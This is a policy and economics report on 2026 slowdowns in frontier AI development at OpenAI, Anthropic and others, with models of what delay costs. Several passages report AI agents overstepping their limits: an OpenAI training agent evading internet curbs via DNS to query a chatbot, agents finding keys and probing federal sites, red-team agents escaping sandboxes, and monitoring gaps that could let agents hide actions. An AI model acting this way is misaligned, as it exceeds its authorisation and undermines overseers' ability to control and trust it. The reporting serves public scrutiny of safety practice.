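OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to search its research environments for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Brockman later said OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects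 so that engineers could work on security.

Part of the slowdown is lasting. OpenAI now scans all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The dates suggest that the incident mattered more than the evidence about Astra for the two-week pause. If the two weeks were over by August 18, as the announcement implies, the pause began no later than August 4. OpenAI decided only on the night of August 6, after tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding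 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The result of those tests better explains why OpenAI slowed work on Astra itself. Its framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development, and the company voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. SB 53 may also have influenced the decision, but this is a guess because OpenAI did not give the law as a reason. The law had required OpenAI to follow its framework since January, and the Midas Project had already accused the company of breaking it over an earlier model. Ignoring the Critical rule would have been a much clearer violation than the one the Midas Project alleged.

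In August, Anthropic took a different public position, arguing that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, it had disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These measures were compatible with its earlier position because they stopped particular tests and training tasks rather than work on a whole model.

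### The September endorsements

On September 12, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In the posts Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis do not commit their companies to stopping anything.

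Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

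Politicians had also begun to threaten the industry. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking the House speaker to keep Congress in session to act on AI, and Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

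The other big developers took different approaches. On September 15, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google went ahead with the launch of its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, less than three weeks after Hassabis's post. It restricted access at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

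### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to answer a research question using only a stored copy of the web. The agent found that it could still make live lookups through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses, and used them to pass questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

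Monitoring detected this quickly. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had based its safety case on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and on the assumption that monitoring would detect any such access.

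OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences again by attacking them. It abandoned training of the model involved. It did not pause work on less capable models. When OpenAI later announced that it was resuming, it mentioned only training and internal use, which suggests that customers never lost access.

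The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that on September 25, hours before the news of the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. For example, they had found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, an outside evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed Transluce's report.

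OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting.

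The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which fits a start on September 20. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider pause later. If the rest continued until September 25, most of the company's frontier training stopped for about six days.

The Wall Street Journal revealed on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI authorised it to do in internal tests. This decision only withheld an existing model, whereas the September pause also delayed training.

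### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training began, and needed time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment.

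Amodei said explicitly that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

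Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic still released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, though it was holding some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. The delay also left the company free to keep improving models it had already pre-trained.

As a second, smaller restraint, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

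### Sorting the causes

| Slowdown | Most likely main cause | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Internal discovery | None known at the start |
| OpenAI cuts staff access to a long-running model, by July | Internal discovery | None known |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | The Hugging Face incident | Substantial, since the victim made the breach public |
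| OpenAI slows development of Astra, August | Internal discovery | Possibly the threat of a legal violation |
| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training, summer | Its own incidents | Possible, after the exposure of OpenAI's failure |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | Internal discovery | Possible effect on how much it stopped |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal discovery | Reporters revealed a decision already made |
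| Anthropic delays pre-training, November to January | The company's own decision | Indirect at most |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | The company's own decision | Indirect at most |
| Meta delays Muse; Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear |

More of these slowdowns began with a company's own discovery than with any other cause. The company tested a model or watched it at work, found something alarming and stopped. This supports the industry's argument that developers know their systems best and have their own reasons to be careful. Mythos is the best example, because it was delayed the longest with the least sign of outside pressure.

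OpenAI's two-week pause is the best evidence that outside pressure led a company to slow down. OpenAI might have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, but after the announcement it could no longer handle the matter privately. A serious enough incident could have led the company to stop training even if nobody else had known, but publicity gave it a much stronger reason to act thoroughly and explain itself.

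The incident may have contributed to Anthropic's summer halt, much as publicity about one workplace affected its neighbours in Johnson's study. Amodei openly treats OpenAI's failure as a warning to the whole industry. But Anthropic had also just discovered that its own models had breached three organisations, which would have been reason enough to halt.

OpenAI acted in September because of a technical fault, and its repairs addressed that fault. Outsiders may have affected the scale of the response. OpenAI stopped one run on September 20 and widened the pause later, while the disclosures about government websites were adding to pressure from legislators. It is also possible that engineers simply needed a few days to work out how serious the fault was.

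Staff pressure seems to have changed how companies talk about slowing down more than what work they stopped. In their July appeal, AI employees asked for government support for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask any employer to halt a particular run. A month later, OpenAI described its slowdown as "pacing", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

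Any single pause is hard to attribute to government action. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and the White House learned of Astra's delay from OpenAI. The threat of legislation probably did more to produce the September endorsements, but company leaders had already partly moved toward that position on their own in June, when Anthropic welcomed the option of a slowdown and OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

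Commercial motives could favor either slowing down or pressing ahead. In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year because the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That postponed a chance to raise money, which makes it harder to dismiss his concern as marketing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, but slowing down AI development might still have been good business for it, since a stolen or misbehaving model could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

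There is therefore good evidence that outside pressure contributed to OpenAI's summer pause, and some evidence that it contributed to Anthropic's. As for the later delay of pre-training, critics can claim at most that Anthropic needed to show that its September call for pacing was sincere. It would have looked insincere if it had slowed nothing by the end of the year, as Sacks had predicted.

### Altman and Brockman on limits

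OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day Amodei published his second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control over its future. They thought every frontier developer should be willing to make that commitment.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first is a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The second is OpenAI's scheme of capability thresholds for the whole industry. In line with the race model, they argue that shared standards would keep careful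 companies from falling behind.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The usual formula is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4.

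Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same test text and divides it into tokens in the same way. But it can miss abilities that matter for safety, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that regulators or companies would need other tests, and it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

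Altman and Brockman also said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) notes that they used the pause to illustrate how hard such decisions are when a company does not know whether its rivals apply comparable standards. OpenAI now plans to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although the figures could help competitors. If rivals did the same, outsiders would have at least one way to see whether the industry was slowing down.

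### Checking a delay from outside

Tech Trenches makes the strongest sceptical case against Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. A company whose chips or data arrived late could describe an ordinary delay in the same words.

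The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research. Amodei writes that an evaluator could make that judgement, but he does not promise that anyone will check compliance or publish a record of how staff used the new model.

The timing also raises suspicion, because Amodei's essay came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The shares rose about 7% the morning the essay came out. Tech Trenches concedes that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded the essay. The commentary also contrasts Amodei's public proposals with a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in October. After the draft leaked, the company's policy staff said they would revise its clause on state laws.

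The prospectus answers part of this objection. Anthropic filed it on October 26, five weeks before the essay, and disclosed in it that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month", saying the purpose was to protect the model weights from theft. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing cannot confirm the exact dates, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay after the listing. The company also presented the delay to investors as a risk to its business.

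Evaluators have confirmed the reason Amodei gives for slowing down. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and reported on November 5. It found that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

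To verify the delay, METR would need a dated schedule from before the decision, evidence that the chips and data would have been ready in November, and records of what the chips were used for instead. Its embedded staff may have enough access to get all three. They could also check the 14-day wait by looking at which research jobs used a new model during its first two weeks.

Outsiders know less about when OpenAI stopped and restarted. For 22 days, the public had no way of knowing that the September pause was over. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

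## What delay costs in growth, health and revenue

Altman and Brockman did not estimate how much OpenAI's September pause weakened its competitive position. A slowdown can cause three kinds of loss. Compliance costs are what a developer spends on the tests, reports, audits and monitoring that a law or its own framework requires. Forgone revenue is what it fails to earn because it sells a model late. Third, everyone else waits longer for whatever the model would have added to their incomes and health.

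Adding these costs together would give a misleading total. If a customer buys a rival's model instead, the developer loses the whole sale, but society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. A delay by one developer also postpones less than a delay by the whole industry, because a capability that one company withholds may soon be available elsewhere. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

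### Compliance and safety work

Paperwork costs a frontier developer little relative to its revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to the Financial Express. Suppose, hypothetically, that new laws forced it to employ 100 more people at $1 million each per year. They would cost about 0.15% of its annualized revenue, and ten times as many people would cost about 1.5%.

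Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. According to a separate company post, safety used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

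Other signs point to a burden of a few percent to a fifth, depending on the resource. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic is moving well over 100 staff to safety and security, which is more than 2% of a workforce that Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300. Outside pressure accounts for only part of this, since a company would do some of the work anyway to protect its own systems.

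### Revenue a developer forgoes

A late model can cost a company much more, because AI products age quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. The draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express. Prices also fall while a company waits. The price of processing text with AI dropped by 97% from the end of 2024 to the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak.

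Meanwhile, Anthropic still has to pay for computing power. It expects to owe SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warned that if it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default.

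A six-week delay could cost Anthropic roughly $4 billion in revenue in one quarter. Its revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. If that growth continued, revenue would reach about $24.9 billion in the next quarter. If the delay pushed the whole growth path back by six weeks, revenue that quarter would be about $20.9 billion instead.

This estimate is probably too high for a delay like the one Anthropic announced in November, because the company kept releasing models and could use the idle chips for other work. It would be too low if customers left for a rival and never returned. Anthropic could survive a loss of this size, since Mowshowitz reports that it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

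Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission, but he gives no total. He has reason to stress the sacrifice, because it makes his commitment to safety more believable. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus gives investors a different impression by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Forgone revenue helps explain why companies resist slowing down, but it poorly measures what the public loses. A better measure would count the economic growth and health improvements that people miss during the delay.

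### Growth bought with a chance of extinction

The best-known economic analysis of that trade-off is by Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of using it also carries a chance, δ, of killing everyone. If people use it for T years, each survivor's consumption rises from c₀ to

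c = c₀e^(gT)

where g is the growth rate, and the chance that anyone survives is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume c every year.

Jones measures a person's wellbeing with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is above 1, wellbeing can never rise above ū, however rich the person becomes.

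Society should go on using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. Another year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a δ chance of losing everything. If δ is 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10. That is more than 6, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

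How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

| γ | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
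| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and society should never start using AI. Under the model, someone who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and someone who rejects any use of AI may disagree only about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%. The model can't determine whether to stop, and Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures.

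The same value of life gives a rough estimate of the cost of a one-year delay. If AI would permanently add one percentage point to yearly growth, starting a year later would leave people about 1% poorer in every later year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that loss is as bad as a 0.17% chance of extinction. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10%, the figure would be about 1.3%. In either case, a delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than the figure given would be worth the lost growth.

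People in poor countries would see delay as a greater loss, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Jones points out that they would rationally accept greater risks than rich people to reach much higher living standards.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones considers a one-time risk of extinction when society starts using AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

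| γ | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption only | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Additional years of life do not lose value the way additional consumption does, and Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change the chance of being alive.

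When Jones gives more weight to the future, assuming infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life. If AI does lengthen life, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also enjoy the longer lives. Someone who cares about the distant future could therefore support either great caution or great risk, depending on whether they expect AI to lengthen life.

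One objection is that Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower limits.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden found that an error in his code had distorted his results on pausing. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones has since written about how much to spend on reducing the risk, as he notes in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

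### Gradual adoption

Waiting can also help society find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

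Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that a new technology will cause one. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would have a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After 10 years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The safest sectors should therefore adopt it first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

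In the model, it is often better to adopt a new technology more slowly when it improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. If people discount the future at 5% a year, lasting damage that grows at 2% a year has a present value of about 33 times its first-year amount. If the damage grows at 4%, the multiple is 100. A short delay, by contrast, takes away only a small part of a long and prosperous future.

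The result depends on strong assumptions. Damage must rise in line with the technology's capabilities and be large enough to outweigh its benefits after a disaster. The published abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is a little more cautious, describing the best adoption path as "typically" accelerating. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If some dangers appear only in use, people would learn less by withholding a model than by releasing it gradually.

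Acemoglu and Lensman's model applies to the use of AI, so it supports staged release more directly than a halt to training. They argue that firms adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. They suggest taxes that differ by sector. Where such taxes are impossible, they think a ban on AI use in the most dangerous sectors may help until the risk is low enough. Such a policy could reduce the losses from delay, for example by letting medical researchers use an AI system that companies could not yet put in charge of a power grid.

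### A break-even calculation in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share, x, of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost x × 62 million lives. If the delay also cut the chance of extinction by d, it would save d × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

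d = x × 62 million / 8.2 billion = x × 0.76%

If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6.2 million more deaths. To save as many people now alive, in expectation, the delay would have to lower extinction risk by 0.076 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. This calculation doesn't establish whether a delay would lower the risk at all.

This calculation counts every death equally, but many of the people who die each year are old and, if saved, might gain fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years. If each prevented death added only ten years, the break-even point would fall to about 0.019 points.

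Large gains in lifespan would not raise the break-even point indefinitely. If AI let everyone live for centuries, each person who died during the delay would lose centuries, but so would everyone killed in an extinction. The break-even point would then return to at most 0.76 points, with the maximum applying if AI would prevent all deaths.

Counting future generations can justify a much longer delay. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity spread through space and survived for billions of years. He calculated that, if all those possible lives count, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

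| What counts | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Lives now, if AI prevents 10% of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.076 points |
| Lives now, if AI prevents half of deaths | 31 million lives | 0.38 points |
| Lives now, if AI prevents all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.76 points |
| Years of life now, if AI prevents 10% of deaths and adds ten years each | 62 million years | 0.019 points |
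| All possible future people | One year of a very long future | Less than 0.0000001 points |

The last row assumes that people who may never exist count as much as those who do, and that a delay would not prevent humanity from developing the technology later. Anyone who rejects either assumption could still use the other rows, which require a much smaller cut in risk than many people would guess.

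### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a less patient conclusion than his 2003 one because it considers only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. If success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

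where P is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any P below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison is with never building superintelligence, while most proposals for a slowdown are about when to build it. For those, Bostrom gives a formula for the best length of wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results such as these:

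| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People should wait longest when safety work is slow but still worthwhile. If it barely reduces the risk, waiting achieves little, and if it reduces the risk very fast, a short wait is enough.

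The short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which he chose to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Using the actual rate of 0.76% in his formula, with a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, raises the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But for delays of a few years, the model greatly overstates the harm of waiting.

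Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait disappears. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would make longer delays much less harmful. Delay would do more harm if there were other threats that superintelligence could remove.

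The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have reason to want it sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. He argues that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore favour shorter waits. But some older people would accept a longer wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

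In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. The paper favours moving quickly towards superintelligence in many cases, but often recommends a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the paper's online discussion, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach.

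### How large and how soon the benefits would be

These calculations depend on how much AI would improve health and incomes. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The break-even calculation shows that these views are compatible. Even if AI would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower extinction risk by only 0.38 percentage points to break even.

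The benefits may also arrive slowly. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. Moderna, for example, designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, so designing it faster could have saved only a few days.

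Slow trials do not always reduce the harm from delay. If every new drug needs eight years of testing, a drug that researchers discover a year late will still reach patients a year late. Delay does less harm if hospitals can test only a limited number of drugs and already have a long queue of promising candidates, because finding more of them a year earlier will help few patients. AI could still help by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, since most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

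Software shows a similar gap between work and results, even though developers can usually release it without trials. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. An estimate based on coding activity would have predicted an increase in releases up to six times the actual one.

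If medical gains fell short in the same proportion, an AI that seemed likely to prevent 10% of deaths would prevent only about 1.7%. A one-year delay would then mean about 1 million more deaths and break even at 0.013 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because medicine differs from software and companies may learn to use AI better. Jones cites earlier research suggesting that new technologies can slow growth at first, while businesses reorganise around them, as happened with electricity.

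### What faster drug review achieved

The best-measured example of regulatory delay comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees. The agency hired more reviewers with the money and agreed to meet deadlines, and its reviews became much faster.

Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to new drugs was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together. At $100,000 per year, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

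Faster reviews might also have led the FDA to approve more drugs that were unsafe. To estimate the maximum harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs that the FDA had reviewed under the new system and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, they calculated a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, so the benefits of faster reviews were at least 2.5 times as large as the harm.

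The study is good evidence that slow approval can lead to deaths even when the regulator means to protect people. But its figures for years of life are converted from money, not based on a count of patients who survived. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, but nobody could reverse an extinction. The result is more relevant to ordinary AI products, such as a tool that helps doctors read scans, than to a model that might escape human control.

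The FDA became faster mainly by hiring more reviewers, not by dropping its safety tests. Governments could speed up regulatory reviews of AI models the same way, by paying for enough evaluators to test several models at once. That would shorten delays caused by staff shortages, but not those caused by safety problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

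## What delay costs against rival companies and China

A developer or country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. The most common objection to slowing AI is based on this risk. The argument has five steps, and each relies on a factual premise that could be wrong.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| A careful developer, or the whole American industry, slows down | The slowdown holds back capability, not just the release of a finished model |
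| Rivals carry on | They can keep up their speed with fewer new models to copy |
| A rival takes the lead | The delay is long enough to use up the lead |
| The new leader is less careful, or answers to an authoritarian government | The rival that benefits is worse than the developer that slowed |
| The world is worse off | Being ahead for a while brings lasting power, and this harm outweighs the risk that the slowdown removed |

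If one American company slows down, other American companies will probably pass it before Chinese companies do. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Google announced a new frontier model while OpenAI's September pause was still in force.

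If another American company overtook Anthropic, it might not be much less careful. On the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored much closer to Anthropic than any Chinese developer did. But nationality doesn't reliably predict how careful a developer is, since xAI scored below two of the three Chinese developers.

### The Trump administration's case for speed

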